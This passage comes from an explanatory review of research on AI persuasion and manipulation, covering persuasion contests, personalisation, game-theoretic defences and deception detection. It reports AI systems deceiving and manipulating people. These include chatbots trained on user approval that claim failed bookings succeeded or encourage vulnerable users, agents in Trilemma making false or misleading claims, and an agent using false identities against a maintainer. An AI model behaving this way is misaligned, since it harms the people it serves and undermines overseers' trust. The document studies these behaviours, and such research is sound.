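The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI had been producing 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders and AI conditions, persuasiveness closely tracked the number of checkable claims.

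The AI therefore seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. The number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did, so this was not clearly honest persuasion. Participants could inspect the reasons they were given, but they had almost no sense of when their partner was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling of having been lied to was 0.05.

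The last experiment used real money: participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p.

### Does knowing the individual help?

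The AI in these contests had instructions to provide information but no profile of the person it was talking to. A modeller who knows the target's goals and beliefs should be able to do better by picking the one argument that matters to that person. For example, a café owner who knows that a passer-by thinks the café is shut only needs to put up a sign saying it is open.

Early results were encouraging for this idea. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's personality, political orientation or moral values. These messages influenced attitudes and intentions across marketing, politics and health.

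The best-known study of personalised conversation is Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In it, 900 participants held ten-minute debates with another person or with GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opposing side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. The information did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

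The 81% figure compares a personalised AI with a human who has no personal information, so it combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the profile. Many people nevertheless took it as proof that personalisation works. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the profile's effect. The original paper reported that this difference was significant, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew the claim because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%, so the profile may have helped a great deal or not at all.

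In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had far more data, from 76,977 participants and 19 language models. They tested three kinds of personalisation. One gave the model the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. The others used this information, along with facts such as age and party, to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

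The two studies also differ in ways that could change the value of a profile:

- GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. The models in the larger study could offer dozens of claims, and some of those were likely to suit the listener anyway.
- The debates had three fixed stages. The conversations in the larger study averaged seven exchanges, which gave even an unpersonalised model a chance to learn what the person thought.
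- Salvi's participants argued for a side that the researchers had assigned to them, while Hackenburg's discussed their own opinions.

The results are compatible, because a gain of half a point out of 100 corresponds to only a few per cent higher odds, which lies inside Salvi's corrected interval. The best reading at present is that a profile adds a little to a conversation with a capable model, but much less than the choice of model or strategy does. Outside an experiment, the profile would usually be less accurate. These participants filled in questionnaires about themselves, whereas a system inferring their traits from chat histories would get many wrong.

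Some other kind of knowledge might help more. A single belief, such as thinking that a café is shut, may matter more than age, party and personality together. But in the 2025 study, giving the model participants' own explanations of their opinions added less than a point. The adversary in the two-square game did gain a lot from tracking individuals, but unlike a chatbot with a profile, it responded to each player's latest choices and controlled all the evidence they saw.

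### From the laboratory to the world

All of these participants had agreed to take part, and most had a financial reason to pay attention. A campaign has to get people's attention first. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news at Oxford, argued with Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier that people who fear AI's effect on public opinion overlook this. They argued that people already have access to more misleading material than they will ever read, so producing more of it, or tailoring it better, changes little unless it reaches people who want it. They wrote before most of the experiments on conversation, but their point applies to those too.

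The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their contests. Among those who replied about policy issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous with a new £1 than those who had talked to a canvasser. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the loss seems to come early.

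If a campaign persuades 2% of voters to have one such conversation, and the effect settles at 1.9 points, the average opinion among all voters moves by 0.04 points. To move it by a whole point, the campaign would have to reach more than half of the electorate while its opponents did nothing.

This calculation is less reassuring when people start the conversation with the AI themselves. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and a company that wanted to influence them wouldn't need to get their attention first. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A fading effect of 13 points might also be enough if the conversation happens the day before an election, or just before someone clicks "buy".

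Other differences between these experiments and real life could make AI either less or more effective at steering people. The human persuaders in these contests were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and they may be harder for an AI to beat when they are talking to a friend or a patient who trusts them. They might also do better face to face. But a company that runs an app can see far more of its users' choices than Dezfouli and colleagues had to learn from, and can test a reward schedule on the users themselves.

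### Nudging AI agents

People increasingly let AI agents search and shop for them, so the agents have become targets too. Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh (2025) gave language models a choice game that other researchers had used to study how nudges affect people. A *nudge* changes how options appear without removing any or changing what they are worth. Players can pay to uncover information about the options before choosing one. The nudges include a preselected default, a suggestion and highlighted information.

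The models were much more susceptible to these nudges than people. Some also paid to uncover far more information than was useful, while others chose without uncovering any. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human choices, changed what they chose but didn't remove their sensitivity to nudges. Newer models may behave differently.

Nudges that the researchers optimised for a model of human decision-making also raised the scores of some language models. A model fitted to one kind of target can therefore work on another, although the adversaries trained for people and for Q-learning transferred poorly. An online shop that designed its pages to steer human customers may already be steering their AI agents without having modelled the agents.

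## Do AI systems manipulate others without being told to?

In most experiments where AI steered people, researchers told the system which way to steer. A system could also manipulate people without being told to, if this helped it achieve another goal. To show that this has happened, we need to know whether anyone asked for the manipulation, whether the system had a model of its target, and whether the effect depended on that model. Most studies answer only one or two of these questions.

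### When a goal rewards manipulation

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* uses causal diagrams, in which arrows link each agent's decision to whatever it affects, to identify when an agent benefits from manipulating another. An agent has an *influence incentive* over anything that would have turned out differently if the agent had not played its best policy. This is a *manipulation incentive* if the thing influenced is another agent's action and the influence leaves that agent worse off. If the influence leaves that agent better off, it is a *cooperation incentive*.

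In the article's example, two people, whom we'll call Mina and Tom, each have an AI assistant that shares their goals but has to learn what those goals are. Mina and Tom each say which of two types of vaccine they want, and then the assistants make the vaccines. Mina's assistant can also poison Tom so that he says nothing.

For example, suppose that each assistant makes one batch, both people can use either batch, Mina wants type 1 and Tom wants type 2. If both speak, each gets one useful batch. If Mina's assistant poisons Tom, his assistant has to guess and makes type 1 half the time. On average, Mina then gets 1.5 useful batches and Tom gets 0.5. Her assistant therefore has a manipulation incentive, although its only goal is to get Mina the vaccine she wants.

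This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of manipulation. A shopper who takes the last loaf of bread changes what the next customer buys and leaves them worse off, but doesn't interfere with anyone's judgement. An incentive to manipulate also means only that manipulation is part of the policy that would best achieve the agent's goal. The agent may never find that policy, or may find it by trial and error without any model of the target.

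The article suggests designing assistants to assume that people want similar things. Suppose Mina isn't sure which vaccine she needs and names the right one only 60% of the time, while Tom always knows. If her assistant assumes that they need the same type, it should let him speak. Both assistants will then make the right vaccine, and Mina will get two useful batches. If it silences him, both assistants must rely on her answer alone, and she gets 1.2 useful batches on average.

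A reader of the article objected that this protection is temporary. Once the assistant knows what Mina wants, Tom's answer is no longer useful to it, and it gains by silencing him whenever he wants something else. Another reader pointed out that in a larger group, the assistant could listen to enough people to be confident and then poison the rest. The author accepts both points and acknowledges that the assumption may be false.

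The article also proves a limit on inverse planning. If a manipulator can make its targets behave in any way, and doesn't care which target behaves in which way, an observer can't infer anything about what a target wants from its behaviour. The same is true when no manipulation takes place but the observer can't rule it out. This matters to developers who train AI systems on users' ratings, because they treat the ratings as evidence of what users want.

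### Training on approval

Training a chatbot to get a thumbs-up from its users can give it an incentive to manipulate them. Users choose the rating, and the training rewards any reply that raises it, including some that may harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training methods would teach a chatbot to give such replies.

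The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and had it talk to users played mostly by another copy of the same model. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot to raise the probability of replies that users liked and lower the probability of replies they disliked. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

The experiment had four settings, and the chatbot learned something harmful in each:

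- Users asked it to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked about politics, and it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.
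- Users discussed problems such as drug use as if with a therapist, and it learned to encourage them.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users like this. Suppose these users approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets approval from 98% of users. To get approval from all of them, it has to tell the two groups apart. The chatbot in the experiment learned to do this, encouraging the vulnerable users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

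The researchers did not ask the chatbot to manipulate anyone, but they created users who would reward manipulation. The chatbot also used information about its target. When two users differed only in the description of their character, it encouraged one and advised the other properly. The descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but it still learned to target such users when the descriptions contained other clues.

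This comparison shows that the description caused the harmful reply, but not that the chatbot represented what the user wanted or believed. It may only have learned to give one kind of reply to one kind of description, like the driver who has learned to brake when a ball appears. The effect on users is also uncertain, because a language model generated their reactions. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward bad advice.

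In a study from the same period that involved real people, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval could teach it to mislead the people checking its answers to factual and coding questions. A model usually has no information about such paid raters, so it can learn tricks that work on most of them but can't tailor its behaviour to each one.

Williams and colleagues found the problem hard to fix. Adding standard safety examples to the training did little, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to notice. After the training, the chatbots often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

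Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. As the models became better at winning over these audiences, they made more misleading claims, even when they were instructed to be truthful. They were competing for a whole audience, so the result doesn't depend on singling out vulnerable individuals.

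There has also been a case outside the laboratory, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to this unintended behaviour. But an AI system can flatter users without modelling them individually, and the update made several changes at once, so the case is weaker evidence of manipulation than of ratings pushing a system towards flattery.

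### Changing what people want

A recommender system, such as the software that selects videos for a feed, can raise its success rate by predicting users' tastes or by changing them. Suppose a woman clicks on 60% of ordinary news stories. If the system shows her outraged political stories for a week, she clicks on only 40% of them, but by the end of the week her tastes have changed and she clicks on 80%. A system that tries to maximise clicks this week should show her ordinary news. A system that tries to maximise clicks over ten weeks should show her the political stories, because its average click rate will be 76% instead of 60%.

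Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh showed in a simulation that an AI system can learn to manipulate users without being told to. Their news recommender learned by trial and error to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because it could then satisfy them more reliably. Micah Carroll and colleagues also found that recommenders trained on long-term engagement shifted the preferences of simulated users. In both cases, the programs were rewarded for engagement but not told to change users' tastes.

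The researchers had to specify how the users' tastes would respond to what they saw, so these experiments show that a recommender can discover and use such a response if it exists, but not how strongly real people's tastes respond. The recommender can do this without representing a mind, because it only needs estimates of which recommendations lead to the most clicks from users with a given history.

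*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but warns that a chatbot could gradually shift users' preferences in a commercially or politically useful direction while seeming to serve their wishes. The paper calls this "preference laundering". Williams and colleagues tried longer interactions, of up to ten steps, and didn't find significantly more harm than in short ones. They think their training method was too unstable to find strategies that take longer to work, so the experiment doesn't show whether better methods would find them.

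### Deceiving other agents

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, is the best-known early example of an AI system that explicitly modeled the people it negotiated with. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private agreements and then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, planned its own, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 online games against people, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

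Meta trained Cicero, an AI that plays the game Diplomacy, to be largely honest. Peter Park and colleagues later pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised England its support. Diplomacy gives players a strong reason to deceive each other, even if an AI's designers try to prevent it. But deception may not explain Cicero's success. In further games with people, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won through better strategy and still struggled with deception and persuasion.

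*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests newer agents in a situation where deception was not part of the task. Four employees of a fictional company ask their AI agents to divide up some work. One of the two data scientists, Alice or Carol, has to work with Bob. Their agents can read private messages in which each woman says she won't work with him because he has harassed her. The agents' instructions forbid them to reveal or even hint at anything their employees have said privately, and another agent keeps asking for the real reason nobody will take the job.

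Unless its rival gives in, an agent in this position can't tell the truth, keep the secret and get its employee the other job all at once. It can still avoid deception by declining to explain or by taking the job with Bob.

In the main experiment, the researchers tested 140 agents for Alice and Carol, using seven open-weight models. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other job. Another 66 misled people with true statements, for example by presenting a minor consideration as the real reason, and 28 did neither. Agents using some closed models made false claims less often. With Claude Opus 5, 4 of 20 did so, and with GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 of 20 did.

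The employees had only asked their agents to handle the work, so the agents came up with the deception themselves. The confidentiality rule made deception more common, but 59% of the agents still misled others without it, compared with 76% under the rule. A stronger rule reduced the share of agents that revealed the secret from 29% to 1%, but deception remained about as common. In a smaller test, about 30 in 100 agents made false claims even after being told never to lie.

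A second experiment gives clearer evidence of the agents' motive. A colleague asks Alice for help at 4 p.m., and Bob then proposes a meeting at the same time. If Alice doesn't mind working with Bob, her agent usually asks the colleague to reschedule. If she wants to avoid him, some agents tell Bob that she is busy and treat the appointment as fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 8 of 10 runs, while several other models did it in at most 2. The appointment was equally easy to move in both versions, so Alice's wish to avoid Bob must explain the difference between them.

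It is less clear whether the agents used a model of their listeners. Some wrote about the other agents' strategies and doubted their stated motives. But the experiments varied what the agents wanted and what they could reveal, and didn't test whether knowing the listener better made the deception more effective. The deception mostly failed to steer others. Only 16 of 70 runs ended with a valid division of the work, because usually neither side gave in. Some agents also offered favours that their employees hadn't approved, but such an offer helped to change the outcome in only one run.

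By contrast, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) told some agents to manipulate others in *CONSCIENTIA*. They simulated a simplified New York City with 150 "Blue" agents trying to reach destinations and 100 "Red" agents trying to talk them into passing billboards. All the agents started as copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and didn't know who was on which side. Over ten rounds, both sides trained on the results of earlier journeys.

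Blue agents reached their destinations 46% of the time before training and 57.3% after the last round. In every round, at least 70.7% of them passed a billboard. They seemed cautious in conversation, rejecting more than 90% of the Red agents' suggestions to go directly to a billboard. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the Red agents succeeded by wearing the Blue agents down. Of the Blue agents that faced one Red agent's attempt, 56.6% passed a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those that faced several.

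The figures don't establish this, because the study counts a Blue agent as manipulated if it passes any billboard for any reason. An agent that gets lost will meet more Red agents and pass more billboards, even if it ignores everything they say. To measure how much the conversations mattered, the researchers would need to compare the same journeys with and without Red agents. Telling only some Red agents the Blue agents' destinations and beliefs could show whether modelling a target made the persuasion work better.

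### Role-play, prompts and judges

Sceptics argue that many of these results show language models acting out familiar stories. Office workers make excuses in fiction and in real life, so a model trained on their words may produce similar excuses without trying to create a false belief. Some of the agents in *Trilemma* also said they might be in a test. Taraz and colleagues report that this didn't make them less deceptive, but we still don't know whether they would behave the same way if they thought the consequences were real.

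*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent that used false identities to press a real open-source maintainer to approve malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive. AISI couldn't determine how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional. Anthropic, which developed the model, later called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

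A system may deceive because it is role-playing, but people who believe the deception can still be harmed. The role-play explanation matters more for predicting when a system will deceive. Most users have little to worry about if a model deceives only in situations that resemble a spy story, but much more if it does so whenever honesty would make an office task harder.

Another objection is that the prompts invite deception. This is clearly true of CONSCIENTIA. The rules of poker and Diplomacy also reward deception, so a bluff based on notes about an opponent is just good play. Keller and Eisenmann describe an earlier test by Thilo Hagendorff in which GPT-4 could work out how to mislead a burglar looking for something valuable, but that test measured only the ability to deceive. Taraz and colleagues themselves cite recent work in which agents rarely schemed unless something in the prompt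 pushed them to.

*Trilemma* does push its agents by closing off the easy ways out, but confidential preferences and awkward questions are common at work, and an agent that handles someone's messages will sometimes face both. Telling a model not to deceive may not be enough, since the model Akbulut and colleagues instructed this way still sometimes used manipulative techniques. Current systems therefore appear to deceive sometimes without being asked, when honesty would conflict with a goal or a rule. The rates in these studies don't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built the situations to produce such conflicts.

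Measuring manipulation is also a problem, because researchers often use other language models to decide what counts as manipulation. In CONSCIENTIA, three AI judges rated how well each traveller had resisted manipulation and whether it was heading for its destination. The second is easier to judge, because seeing that a traveller has taken a detour doesn't require knowing whether someone manipulated it into doing so. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance, the judges' agreement was only 0.20 on resisting manipulation, compared with 0.65 on heading for the destination.

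This objection is weaker when there is a fact to check, such as whether a chatbot booked the flight it says it booked, or whether an agent tried to move an appointment that it says can't be moved. In *Trilemma*, people also reviewed every case the AI judges had labelled deceptive, though the judges may have missed others.

Intent is harder to judge. In 20 of the 41 cases of false claims in *Trilemma*, the agent's written reasoning acknowledged that the claim was false. In 18 of those 20, the agent then argued the doubt away before sending the message. The chatbots trained on user ratings similarly tended to justify harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it can't prove that a system meant to deceive. Someone who reads the reasoning to check for deception may also find a sincere-sounding explanation of why there isn't any.

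## How can a target protect itself from being predicted and steered?

A modeller can steer a target reliably only if it can predict the target's response. The target can spoil the prediction by acting at random, misleading the modeller or withholding information. It can also look for signs that someone is deceiving it, and stop cooperating when it finds them.

### Acting at random

Suppose Anne and Ben play matching pennies for 1 point a round. Anne wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Ben shows heads 60% of the time and Anne knows this, she can show heads every round. She then wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, so Ben loses 0.2 points a round on average. If he shows heads exactly half the time, he loses nothing on average, whatever she does. He could even tell her his policy, as long as she can't see his coin before she chooses.

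Anne would also need something like 100 rounds to notice a small bias and be fairly confident that Ben isn't just tossing a coin. In 100 rounds, he will show heads about 60 times, and a fair coin has about a 3% chance of giving at least 60 heads.

Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues, in *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, tested how well randomising works against people. Their 304 participants played hackers attacking a network. In each of 50 rounds, a player could attack one of five computers, some of which the defender had turned into decoys. Players gained 10 to 20 points for a successful attack and lost 5 to 20 for hitting a decoy.

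Players who faced the same decoys in every round averaged 612 points out of a possible 750. When the defender picked the decoys at random, with probabilities taken from a Nash equilibrium, players averaged 248. Even an attacker who knew those probabilities could have expected only about 447. A third defender moved its decoys according to where it had caught attackers before, and players averaged 173 against it. But it followed a fixed formula, so an attacker who knew the formula might have predicted the decoys.

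Ben loses nothing by tossing a coin because heads and tails are equally good for him. In most choices, though, some options are better than others. For example, the woman who values lunch at café B 3 points more than lunch at café A would lose an average of 1.5 points per lunch if she hid this preference by eating at each café half of the time.

### What the modeller risks

Anne takes a risk when she shows heads every time. If Ben notices and switches to tails, she loses 1 point a round, five times as much as she was gaining. A policy's *exploitability* is how much more it could lose to an ideal opponent than equilibrium play would. *StratFormer* (2026) points out that a best response can be highly exploitable if the model behind it is wrong. This gives the target some protection, because a modeller that fears a trap has to exploit the target less aggressively.

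A modeller can limit how much it relies on its prediction by using a *restricted Nash response*, which Michael Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007. The modeller imagines an opponent who must follow the prediction with probability p and can otherwise do anything, then finds an equilibrium of that game. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) interprets p as the modeller's confidence in its model.

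Suppose Anne predicts that Ben will show heads 60% of the time, and p is 0.5. The imaginary Ben can show heads 40% of the time when he is free to choose, which brings his overall rate to 50% and leaves Anne nothing to exploit. He can cancel the bias this way until p reaches 5/6, when he has to show tails every time he is free. Anne should therefore toss a coin if p is below 5/6 and always show heads if it is above.

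Larger games allow more gradual compromises. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) tested one flawed opponent in Leduc hold'em, a miniature version of poker. The restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the gain a best response would have made, and was only 6% as exploitable. According to *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), varying p produces the best available trade-offs between gain and exploitability.

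*Safe exploitation* is a stricter approach. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines it as trying to exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing, on average, at least what equilibrium play would earn. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a modeller can do this by tracking how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and never risking more than that. For example, a poker player who has gained 5 chips from an opponent's mistakes can risk up to 5 chips on a guess about how that opponent plays.

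This rule would protect Ben completely. As long as Anne tosses a coin, she gains nothing from his bias, so she never has any winnings to risk. In very large games such as no-limit Texas hold'em, the modeller has only an approximate equilibrium strategy, so Jeary and Turrini propose guaranteeing that strategy's worst-case payoff instead.

Li and Huang's program checks each new policy before using it. It counts the opponent's actions and treats a pattern as a weakness only when the evidence puts it more than 10 percentage points away from equilibrium play. It then works out a restricted response and calculates the most this policy could lose to any opponent. If that loss would exceed a preset limit, the program tries a lower p. It stayed within its limit in all 36,000 audited hands. A program that used the same model but mixed best responses with equilibrium play exceeded the Leduc limit by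 a factor of about 14.

A target can benefit from this caution. The program would probably never act on Ben's bias, which is exactly 10 points from equilibrium. Another program in the study, which waited for stronger evidence before acting, never exploited any of 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions. But not every modeller has a reason to be cautious. A company that tests a new offer on a million customers loses very little if it is wrong about one of them.

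### Misleading the modeller

If a modeller learns about its target from the target's behaviour, the target can teach it something false. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a ranger who can patrol only one of two nature reserves at a time. A poacher picks a reserve to raid, and loses 1 if the ranger is there. Depending on black-market prices, the poacher is equally likely to be one of two types:

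| Poacher's gain from a successful raid | Reserve 1 | Reserve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 3 | 1/3 |
| Type B | 1 | 1 |

If the ranger knew she was facing type A, she would patrol reserve 1 three-quarters of the time, and the poacher would expect to gain nothing from either reserve. Against type B, she would split her time equally between the two reserves. So a type-A poacher can gain by behaving like type B until she believes he is type B. She then patrols reserve 1 only half the time, and he expects to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1 from raiding it.

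The ranger can defend herself by patrolling so that poachers do worse when they imitate another type. When she divides her time equally, type B doesn't care which reserve he raids. If she patrols reserve 1 very slightly more than half of the time, type B will choose reserve 2. A type-A poacher who wants to pass as type B then has to raid reserve 2 as well, where he expects to lose 1/3, so he does better by behaving as himself. This raises the ranger's average payoff from 0 to 0.2475, almost the 0.25 she would get if poachers never pretended. But Gan and colleagues proved that, in general, even finding a policy close to the ranger's best one can be computationally intractable.

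The café in the bakery example could use the same trick. When the bakery tossed a coin, it earned 3.5 on average and the café earned 0.5. If the café instead opens every morning, whatever the bakery does, the bakery will conclude that the café prefers mornings and will do best by baking bread. The café then earns 1 and the bakery earns 2.

The café earns less at first by keeping up the pretence. Each day the bakery tries baking cakes, the café opens in the morning and earns 0, instead of the 1 it would have earned by opening in the afternoon. If the bakery experiments for a week, the café gives up 7, and needs two weeks at an extra 0.5 a day to earn it back.

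*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its *maximin* by acting as if it had different payoffs. The maximin is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The bakery's maximin is 2, because it always earns at least 2 by baking bread.

The café can therefore do just as well with a less destructive lie. It can act as if opening in the afternoon is worthwhile only when the bakery commits to baking cakes every day, and open in the morning otherwise. The bakery then does best by baking cakes every day, which earns it 3 instead of 2, while the café still earns 1. The café has to know the bakery's payoffs to find such a lie, and the lie works only if the bakery believes that the café's behaviour reflects its real preferences.

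### Noticing that something is wrong

The receiver in the ultimatum game couldn't recognise a sender that passed as random, because its list of types didn't include such a sender. Alon and colleagues give the receiver a way to notice when no type on its list fits. After every offer, the receiver runs two tests on each type.

The first test checks whether the offers look typical of the type. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers that this type might have made and compresses each one with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. If the real sequence shrinks unusually more or less than the simulated ones, the type fails the test. When a type's actions don't depend on what happened before, the receiver can instead compare how often each action appears with how often that type should produce it.

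The second test checks whether the receiver has earned about as much as it should have by now. In the earlier made-up example, the first four offers were 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which total 0.9. A random sender's first four offers would total 0.9 or less only about 5% of the time. A test that rejects the lowest 10% of totals would therefore rule out the random type in round 4, when Bayes' rule still gave that type a probability of 100%.

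A type that fails either test stays ruled out for the rest of the game. When no type is left, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a fixed policy. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every further offer, so neither side gets anything. In a zero-sum game, it chooses the move with the best worst case.

The threat to reject everything works because the sender can simulate the receiver and so knows which offer would end the game. In the simulations, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make some higher ones to pass the detector's tests. When it could no longer pass them profitably, it made an offer that triggered the detector. With one choice of settings, the detector reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

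The receiver gained less than this suggests. Without the detector, it got about 0.1 a round. With the best settings, it got about twice that from a sender with a threshold of 0.1. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 would have lost too much by continuing to pass the tests, and the receiver got less than 0.1 from it under all but the loosest settings. The ratio therefore improved partly because the sender got less.

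A receiver using the detector also punishes innocent partners. A truly random sender offers 0.5 on average, but the receiver earned only about 0.4 from one, even at the loosest settings. At strict settings, the detector almost always raised a false alarm. The settings behind the 40% figure accept only totals in the middle 40% of what a type would produce, so a partner can fail even by being too generous. A truly random sender would therefore have a 60% chance of failing any given round, and one failure is enough to rule it out.

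In the best result for each case, the detector raises the receiver's reward by 0.1 a round against the low-threshold deceiver and lowers it by 0.1 a round with a truly random sender. On those figures, it helps overall only if the receiver meets such deceivers more often than random senders. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the detector's pass-or-fail result with a measure of how well each type fits, which could make the response less severe.

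The detector did better in the game with two hidden payoff tables, where a depth-2 column player had been winning 2 points a round by seeing through the row player's bluff. The row player detected that these moves didn't fit any column player it knew and switched to the cautious policy, which in this game meant playing honestly. The column player then got 0 points a round.

Alon and colleagues concede that a deceiver imitating a known type perfectly would pass both tests. It would do little harm while the imitation lasted, because a deceiver perfectly imitating a random sender would have to make offers that average 0.5. But it could behave well for most of the game and then cheat in the last round, when the receiver can no longer retaliate.

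### Can language models spot deception?

The detector works on numbers, but most deception between people or AI agents happens in words. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to find deceivers in the party game Avalon. In this version, two of the five players are secretly evil and can sabotage the group's missions. A good player, the investigator, tries to identify the two evil players from the mission results and the discussion.

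The best version of their detector named exactly the right pair in 18 of 25 new games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, GPT-5.6 Sol got 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 12. Random guessing would get about 4. With so few games, the gap between 18 and 16 could easily be due to chance, but all the models clearly did better than guessing.

The training helped less in 20 games played by people. The same detector named the right pair in 7 of them, compared with 4 for the untrained model given the same prompt. With a different prompt, the untrained model was right in 8. The trained detector improved at judging players from round to round, but its final verdicts weren't reliably better.

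The people played a slightly different version of the game, which may explain some of the drop. Another likely reason is that language models wrote the training discussions, with instructions on which tactic each player should use. Real liars may leave fewer or different clues. Saad and colleagues haven't tested the detector outside Avalon.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In WOLF, a 2025 study that Joshi cites, language models playing the similar game Werewolf were right about 52% of the time when judging whether other players were being deceptive. The true figure is uncertain because the study relied on the speakers' own reports of whether they had been honest. People may not be a better safeguard, since those who talked to persuasive AI systems could barely tell when the AI was making things up. For now, a target is probably safer checking a claim than judging the speaker's sincerity.

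### Keeping information back

A target can also give the modeller less to learn from, but this is difficult because people reveal things about themselves without meaning to. The users whose ChatGPT histories revealed something about their personalities had mostly been asking for help with other things. Sharing a little less may not help much either, since Park and colleagues' simulations stayed almost as accurate without most of each interview.

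Refusing to share can be revealing too. Suppose an insurer has three customers, whose claims will cost it £200, £400 and £600 a year. It charges customers who share their driving records what it expects them to cost, and charges the rest the average of their expected costs. If nobody shares, they all pay £400. The safest driver can save £200 by sharing, which raises the average for the other two to £500. The middle driver then shares too, and the insurer can infer that the last one will cost it £600. Economists call this *unravelling*. A rule against asking for the records would protect the last driver, but the safest driver would pay more.

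Privacy also doesn't protect against methods that work on people in general. The adversary that timed the "no-go" signals needed no data on the person playing. Hiding a player's choices would have hindered the adversary in the two-square game more, because that adversary relied on those choices to place its rewards.

Keeping a single fact private can still make a big difference if the modeller's plan depends on it. For example, if the prosecutor doesn't know the judge's exact threshold for convicting, he needs a more informative test to be certain of persuading her. She gets 70% of her verdicts right if he knows that her threshold is 50%, but 80% if he knows only that it is between 50% and 60%. So the judge gets better evidence by keeping her threshold private, unless the prosecutor is willing to risk guessing it.

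### The value of being predictable

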